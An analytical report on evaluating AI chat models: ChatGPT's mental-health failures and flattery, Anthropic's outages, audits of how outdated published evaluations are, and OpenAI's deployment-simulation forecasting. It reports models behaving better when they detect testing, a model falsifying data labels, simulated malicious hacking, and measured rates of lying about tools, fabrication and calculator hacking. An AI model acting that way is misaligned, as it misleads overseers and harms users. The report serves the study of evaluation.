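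By then the harm was much more serious than flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

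GPT-5 launched in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot or for how it responded to signs of delusion or mania. On 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add both to its standard safety testing for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies for two versions of ChatGPT's default model.

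| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August version did worst on the two tests created after its launch. This is partly because OpenAI deliberately built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The score of 27.3% therefore doesn't show how often the model failed in ordinary use. The method also favors the later version, since a model that fails on different cases will do better on a set chosen from its predecessor's failures.

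Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test had shown. They judged more than 1,800 responses and found that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. In the automated mental health test, its failure rate was about 90% lower than the August version's. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the October version's lead over GPT-4o should be larger than its lead over the August version. The clinicians' figures are probably the safer guide, although any two clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses, and chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

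In August 2025, after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By October it was testing its models on long, difficult conversations, and it estimated that the latest ones were more than 95% reliable in them. More than two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour.

The next tests covered risks that build up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described short "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries increased the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% where the user might harm someone else. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In August 2026,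 16 months after Raine's death, OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.6 with its first dedicated tests for users under 18 and a mental health benchmark in which simulated users pressure the model.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model. The first, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people were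 affected much more than others.

Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or make obvious errors in code. The other came from a flaw in the compiler for Google's AI chips, and sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Engineers had trouble tracking it down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next.

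Ordinary benchmarks are poor at catching a fault that sends a small share of requests to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of 1,000 test questions are misrouted and the model gets all eight wrong, its score falls by less than a point, well within the usual margin of error. Anthropic gave another reason, that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right answer. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company promised more sensitive tests, which it would run continuously on its live systems.

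Seven months later, users again found faults before Anthropic did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it tried to speed up sessions left idle for over an hour by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
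- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. Some employees were using a different build from the public, and an unrelated internal experiment made the second fault harder to reproduce. The API was unaffected, so a researcher testing Claude through it would have found nothing wrong. Most of the faults were in the product around the model, while the continuous checks that Anthropic had promised in 2025 were for the servers.

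Customers were angry about the delay as well as the faults. In *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), LeadDev complained that the explanation took seven weeks, during which people assumed they were causing the problem themselves. Some users said they felt "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples had enabled it to find the faults.

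### The dispute over learning from release

One reason to learn from a model's release is that some problems are too rare to study reliably beforehand. The month-long study with 981 volunteers was large enough to detect common effects, but if 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania, a group that size would include fewer than one of them on average. A company would need about 43,000 volunteers to expect 30 such cases. Uses also change after launch, as OpenAI found when more people turned to ChatGPT for personal advice. Anthropic's routing fault depended on how live traffic moved between servers, which a laboratory test of the model would not reproduce.

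OpenAI did not need a large number of users to find the flattery in its GPT-4o update, because a single question about soggy cereal was enough to reveal it. A researcher had warned about sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. To catch the problem and fix it before launch, OpenAI needed a few hundred suitable prompts and a rule that a bad result would delay the release.

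Emotional dependence was a known risk too. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers examined Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI friends. Many users fell in love with these friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees argued at the time that adults should be free to use such products as they wished.

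That argument from freedom depends on people knowing what they are choosing. Bing's first users had joined a preview, so they could expect an unfinished product. ChatGPT's users received the April 2025 update by default, and although Altman announced it as an improvement in "intelligence and personality", nobody told them that testers had doubts. A volunteer in a study learns about the risks, can refuse and can get help afterwards. Asking for consent to every small software change would be impractical, and people would soon stop reading the requests. Asking is much more reasonable when a company's own testers have raised a concern about a product that people confide in. OpenAI's proposed alpha phase would ask for consent to some updates, although people who volunteer may be less vulnerable than those who don't.

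OpenAI can also learn about rare harms by releasing a model to a small share of users first. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. A rollout to 1% of them would reach 12 million people, of whom about 8,400 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week at OpenAI's estimated rate. That is enough to measure a fairly small change in the rate, if the company decides beforehand to look for it and waits long enough for slow effects to appear.

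## How soon evaluations appear after a release, from launch day to clinical trials

A staged rollout can produce evidence within days, but most published evidence about a chat model takes much longer to appear. Developers usually publish a system card at launch, and outsiders can run automated tests soon afterwards. Preprints typically appear some months after release, journal articles after more than a year, and randomised trials later still. Slower studies are often more careful, so the best evidence tends to be about older models.

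### System cards and the first outside tests

A system card can appear on launch day because the developer tests the model beforehand and decides how long to spend on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models.

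A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests, since a company can run automated ones on many machines at once. But some questions take weeks or months to answer, as in OpenAI's month-long study of how ChatGPT affects its users. Developers may also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so it matters which version they tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, reports that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

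In 2025, several companies published their cards late or not at all. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product (Fortune, 2025). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a card, although it and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google published a six-page card three weeks after making the model available as a "preview" (Fortune, 2025). The company said it had tested the model before release, but people were using it before outsiders had a report to check.

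OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model, Fortune reported. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Brookings, a think tank, says the report must describe the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments. New York and Illinois have passed related laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

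The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Companies that sign a code of practice must submit a safety report before release and update it as risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the act.

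These duties mainly concern very serious risks. Sycophancy is not among the contents Brookings lists for California's report, so a company could probably comply and still launch an update as flattering as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A company can also publish a system card that leaves out something it promised. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under California's SB 53 that committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.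 The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law, and it did assess the models under its separate Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. The cards don't include the rating that OpenAI said it would give, whether or not this breaks the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It argues that California needs a stronger evaluation system to support this approach.

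Outside testers need less cooperation from the developer once they can reach a model through its API. SpiralBench, which tests how chatbots respond to delusional users, had results for GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, about a week after the launch. Kirgis and colleagues, who also used human graders and tested the chat interface, published in 2026. The SpiralBench result was out of date within two months because the GPT-5 endpoint's behaviour had changed by October.

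### Three audits of published research

In December 2022, researchers published scores for ChatGPT within three weeks of its release. Three audits from 2026 show that this speed was unusual.

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared general-purpose language models with one another, with people or with some other standard. She measured a model's age as the number of days between its release and the publication's first appearance online. If a publication tested several models, she used the newest one she could identify. She also checked whether the same developer had already released a successor.

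| Year of publication | Publications | Median model age | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 365 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 654 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 996 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97.0% |

Some of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was only 13 months old at the end of that year and nobody could have published an evaluation of it two years after its release. The median fell slightly in 2026, but the oldest tenth got older and even more publications appeared after a successor had been released, so the fall doesn't show that researchers were catching up. Comparisons between years are also approximate because Gabashvili changed how she found publications. Existing reviews supplied 177 of the 190 from 2023 but only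 8 of the 732 from 2026.

The median age was 218 days for preprints and about 505 days for journal articles.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, the medical database. For 5,775 of them, they could calculate the lag between the release of the newest model named in the title or abstract and each study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

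A rising lag is what we would expect if researchers simply went on using the same models. A model with no further releases gets one quarter older every quarter. To separate this drift from changes in what researchers test, Bin Tareaf and colleagues wrote the mean lag in quarter $t$ as

$$L_t=\sum_f w_{ft}\,\ell_{ft}$$

where $w_{ft}$ is the share of studies whose newest model belongs to family $f$, and $\ell_{ft}$ is the mean lag of those studies. They then kept the shares at their 2023 values and let only the lags change.

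Suppose every study starts with a lag of one quarter. Model A, which 80% of studies test, never gets another release, while model B, which 20% test, gets one every quarter. Ten quarters later, A's lag is 11 quarters and B's is still 1. If researchers keep testing the two models in the same proportions, the mean lag is $0.8\times11+0.2\times1=9$ quarters. If half of A's share moves to B, the mean is $0.4\times11+0.6\times1=5$ quarters. The mean then rises by 4 quarters instead of 8, so the move to newer releases offsets half of the increase.

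In the medical literature, the fixed 2023 mix would have produced a mean lag of 10.92 quarters by the second quarter of 2026, compared with the actual 6.08. The lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, but it grew by 0.329. Researchers' moves to newer models therefore offset

$$1-\frac{0.329}{0.753}\approx 56\%$$

of the drift, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. They were updating what they tested, but too slowly to keep the lag from growing.

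The figure of 6.08 quarters may be too high because Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5. A 2025 study that identifies its model only as "ChatGPT" may have tested a much newer model. This grouping can't explain the whole trend, since the lag also grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among studies that named a family still receiving releases in 2024 or later.

Randomised trials tested especially old models. The median trial used a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, the median model age was 4.62 quarters higher in trials than in other empirical studies. The mean was only 1.57 quarters higher, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

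Age is a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer may release a strong model and a cheap, weaker one on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, therefore measured capability. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=\text{ECI}_{\text{best public model}}-\text{ECI}_{\text{best model in the paper}}$$

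on the date of the test. From 112,303 search results they selected 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields, and they could calculate the gap for 12,668.

The median gap was 10.45 points, a little less than the difference between one major generation of models and the next. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. Researchers tested the best available model in about 17% of papers. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast as the best ones.

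The size of this gap depends heavily on when the evaluations are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that researchers ran the test 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and had a scored model, the median was 3.52. The best model was ahead of the typical paper's model under every assumption, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

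### One study, several different lags

The audits' figures are not interchangeable. For example, a developer might release the best available model in January 2024, and researchers might test it that July. A rival then releases a better model in October, and in February 2025 the first developer releases a new version under the old family name. The researchers publish their results on the original model in July 2025.

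| Audit | Date used for the study | How the model counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | July 2025 | By its own release date | 18 months |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | July 2025 | By the newest release in its family | 2 quarters |
| Gringras and Salahshoor, if the paper gives the test date | July 2024 | By its capability | No gap |
| Gringras and Salahshoor, if it doesn't | January 2025 | By its capability | The rival's lead in ECI points |

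The same difference in dating helps explain why the median preprint is seven months behind in Gabashvili's data and one quarter behind in the medical records. The selection of papers also matters, since Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate a lag only for the 36% of preprints that named a model in the title or abstract.

Audits that use similar definitions agree more closely. The median model in the health-related publications Gabashvili audited was 14.2 months old, the same figure that a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers had found.

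### Why researchers publish on old models

Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the 538 articles whose model had an identifiable successor, 494 (92%) came out after the successor's release. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share would have been 74%, because for 398 articles the successor was already available at submission.

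These dates show only the last submission, so the delay that Gabashvili places before peer review may include months of peer review at journals that rejected the manuscript.

Gabashvili found that preprints tested more recently released models than journal articles did, even when she compared preprints' posting dates with the dates journals received their manuscripts. The difference was 109 days after she adjusted for the year of publication and how she had found the publications. It disappeared in a larger analysis that also adjusted for the model tested, but that result isn't very informative because the model and the year together largely determine the model's age.

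Cost and access are plausible causes, but there is little evidence for them. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that researchers without money for API access may test whatever is free. They planned to compare each paper's model with the best affordable one, but didn't have the historical prices. They did find 4,014 papers whose main model had a more capable sibling, released within 90 days of it and available at the time of testing. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 ECI points.

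Much of this comes from one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day reduced the median to 8.54. A researcher may also have a good reason to choose the weaker model, for instance that it is the one free users get.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that the age of the models in trials comes mainly from what researchers choose to test, not from how long trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other study designs.

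Their comparison can't support that conclusion because of how they date the models. They assign a study that names GPT-4 the date of the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers tested the original version two years earlier. A slow trial and a quick preprint on the same model family therefore have the same lag if they come out in the same quarter. They also count a trial that began with ChatGPT in 2023, when that was a reasonable choice, as a trial of a discontinued model if it appears in 2025. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of models still receiving updates.

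Gringras and Salahshoor's data suggest that slow projects may matter more than the choice of an older model. The median gap was 3.52 points in papers that gave the test date, and would be a similar 3.83 across all papers if the others tested their models a year before publication. The typical researcher may therefore start with a fairly current model and publish about a year after testing it. However, researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of peer review.

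Few papers seem to use very old models deliberately. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model recorded was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others referred to "ChatGPT" without a version.

Gabashvili found no clear sign that human evaluation added to the delay before submission, even though trials that involve people take time to organise. However, she could not determine who had judged the answers in 60% of cases. None of the three audits has the date on which researchers chose their model, so nobody can properly tell whether a delay came from choosing the model late or from a slow project.

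### What a result about an old model is still worth

"GPT-4o made these mistakes in January 2025" remains true after OpenAI releases a better model, but restating it as "AI makes these mistakes" can mislead readers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A doctor who reads only the abstract may decide against using a current model because of a weaker one's results.

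A finding that models can't do something may be out of date within months. Findings that they can do something last longer, because newer models can usually solve the kinds of problem older ones could, although updates sometimes make a model worse at particular tasks. Findings about users probably last longer too. In the Oxford-led trial of medical advice, people left out important symptoms and failed to pick out the right suggestion, and a more capable model would not automatically solve either problem.

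Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers that report failures tested weaker models, and found no reliable difference. The models in papers with negative conclusions were on average 0.29 ECI points closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive ones, but the confidence interval included zero. None of the three audits reran old studies on current models, so they don't show how many conclusions would change.

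Old models can also be the right ones to test. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API after retiring it from ChatGPT, so businesses could still be using it. Gabashvili warns against judging a study's quality by how new its model is, because this would discourage researchers from repeating earlier work.

### Reporting, updating and replacing the model

The easiest remedy is better reporting. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version number, access date or similar detail in 83% of comparative evaluations but only 50% of randomised trials. They searched only titles and abstracts, so the other trials may have given the version elsewhere, and their conclusion that nobody could tell which version half the trials had tested goes too far. In an earlier check of 159 papers in leading medical journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% reported the model version, but only 50.9% reported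 the date of the queries, 49.1% the exact prompt and 6.3% whether the model had web access.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers these details and how researchers used reasoning, tools and repeated runs. They would have journals reject without review any paper that omits the exact model version, whether the model was reasoning, or what the results are meant to represent. The last requirement would stop researchers from presenting a test of a cheap model as a test of the best AI available. Stating all three would add about two sentences to a paper.

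The separate specification for VERSIO-AI sets a different minimum, the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two minimums. Any minimum should include the test date. It is easy to record, helps readers find out which silent updates came before the test, and would replace the guess that makes the size of the capability gap so uncertain. Any minimum should also include whether the model's reasoning mode was on, since only 21.2% of full papers on models with such a mode reported this.

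A reporting checklist is unlikely to achieve much unless journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials, has listed the algorithm's version as an item to report since 2020. Better reporting wouldn't make studies appear sooner, but it would help readers judge whether a result applies to the model they use.

Gabashvili suggests publishing the evidence before the finished article. Researchers would release the questions, code, answers and test dates as a numbered version, and journals could certify the work later. When a new model came out, anyone could run the same test and add a version. This would suit automated benchmarks, where a rerun may cost little more than the API fees. Repeating a study like the Oxford-led trial would be much harder, because it would need another 1,300 people each time.

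Early publication has drawbacks as well. Published test questions can end up in training data, so some should stay private. Errors also spread before reviewers see them, as did the overstated claim in Kung and colleagues' preprint. Gabashvili did not test her proposal.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose treating the model in a clinical trial as a replaceable component. Researchers could choose the newest model when they register the trial and switch to a later one under rules set in advance. The trial would then test whether patients do better when their clinic uses an up-to-date chatbot, a question that stays relevant after any particular model is gone.

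Changing models during a trial makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a trial has 600 patients, and the researchers switch from model A to model B after the first 300. Throughout the trial, they randomly assign half the patients to the chatbot and half to ordinary care. If A raises the share of correct decisions by 2 percentage points and B raises it by 8, the average benefit is 5 points, which is not the effect of either model. The researchers can estimate each effect separately, but each estimate will use only half the patients, so its confidence interval will be about 1.4 times as wide.

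Researchers would also need to keep assigning patients to ordinary care after the switch. Otherwise they could mistake a change in the patients, such as a flu season, for an effect of the new model. They need to fix the rules for switching beforehand, so that nobody can drop a model just because its results are disappointing, and check that each new model is safe before patients use it. With these precautions, a replaceable-model trial seems a good design for deciding whether to adopt chatbots as a service, though a conventional trial is still better for finding out how well one particular version works.

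### When the test is older than the model

A study can also be out of date because its questions are too easy, even if it tests the latest model. Publishing faster does not fix this. As models approach full marks, a benchmark becomes saturated and can no longer show much of the difference between them.

A simple form of the statistical method behind the ECI shows why. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

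$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is the model's ability and $d$ the question's difficulty. Suppose all the questions are equally difficult. A gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 60% would raise a score of 95% to only about 96.6%. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the first difference is about three times its standard error and the second only about 1.3 times. The same improvement would be clear in the middle of the scale but could pass for chance near the top.

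SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, may already show this effect. The scores that Gringras and Salahshoor collected imply about 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. ECI rose by about 12 points both from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, but the benchmark score rose by 30 percentage points in the first case and only 8 in the second. Saturation is probably only part of the explanation, because the software around the model or its reasoning settings also changed between these tests. Still, no later model can score more than about 19 points above Opus 4.6, however much better it is at programming.

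Safety ratings can also reach the top of their scale. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. A successor could be far more dangerous and still get the same rating, so OpenAI would need harder tests or a higher level to show the difference.

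## Predicting behaviour in use before release, 2025 to 2026

A harder test is little help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with users. In 2026 OpenAI published a method to avoid this problem by replaying real conversations using the unreleased model and counting the failures.

### How awareness of a test distorts the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a given kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the measured rate will be 1%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 96% of the test prompts, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, and the new model will look five times safer.

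In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0%. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. "Metagaming" is their broader term for reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

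Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because a model may be less careful when it believes its surroundings are fake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking challenges in which the UK AI Security Institute made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking the suppliers of open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its chain of thought, so the institute could not tell how far the results apply to real systems.

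Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days to test Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

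### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
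2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any discoveries to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (another model, which labels each reply), and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

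For example, someone may have sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a tax form. The simulation shows GPT-5.4 the exchange through the sixth message, including GPT-5.2's five answers, and records GPT-5.4's reply.

If the grader finds a certain kind of misbehaviour in $K$ of $N$ simulated replies, the predicted rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

The added half keeps the rate above zero when the grader finds nothing. Williams and colleagues then measure how far the prediction is from the real rate $r$ by the symmetric multiplicative error,

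$$E=\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\;\frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, predictions of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect prediction has an error of 1.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing search results. They did not track sycophancy, although they could have graded the same replies for it. A replay with such a grader would probably have exposed the flattery of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

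### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5. Its most widely reported result compares how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual test predicted whether rates of forbidden content would rise or fall from one model to the next. The usual test is a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only forbidden content. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

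The simulation's 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and the older test's 54% is 7 out of 13. Three of the older test's six misses concern extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7. If we count every change in forbidden content for which both methods gave a prediction, however small the change, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The simulation was probably better, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

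The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure in its key points but omits that it applies only to large changes. This matters because a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. It has only forecasts, some of which predict large changes that don't happen. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight correctly predicted the direction of the change.

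The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
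| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation was better). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

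A few common faults largely determined the average. The large success on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled the large failure on fabricated facts, and the average would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts had been left out. OpenAI has since said its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. The overall result is therefore weak evidence against the method, but it gives a developer little reason to trust any single forecast.

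One remedy is to compare the simulated rates of two models, instead of comparing a simulated rate with a real one. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were far too low, but the small difference between them correctly predicted that the real rate would hardly change. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way.

To avoid misleading themselves, Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected an error that had made their method look better than it was: they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. However, the headline forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The March forecasts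 were not significantly better at the 5% level than the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the older test (p = 0.13).

### Whether the model could tell

The evidence on evaluation awareness is stronger. The researchers gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, along with about 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

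GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests, depending on the kind. The simulation's awareness rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

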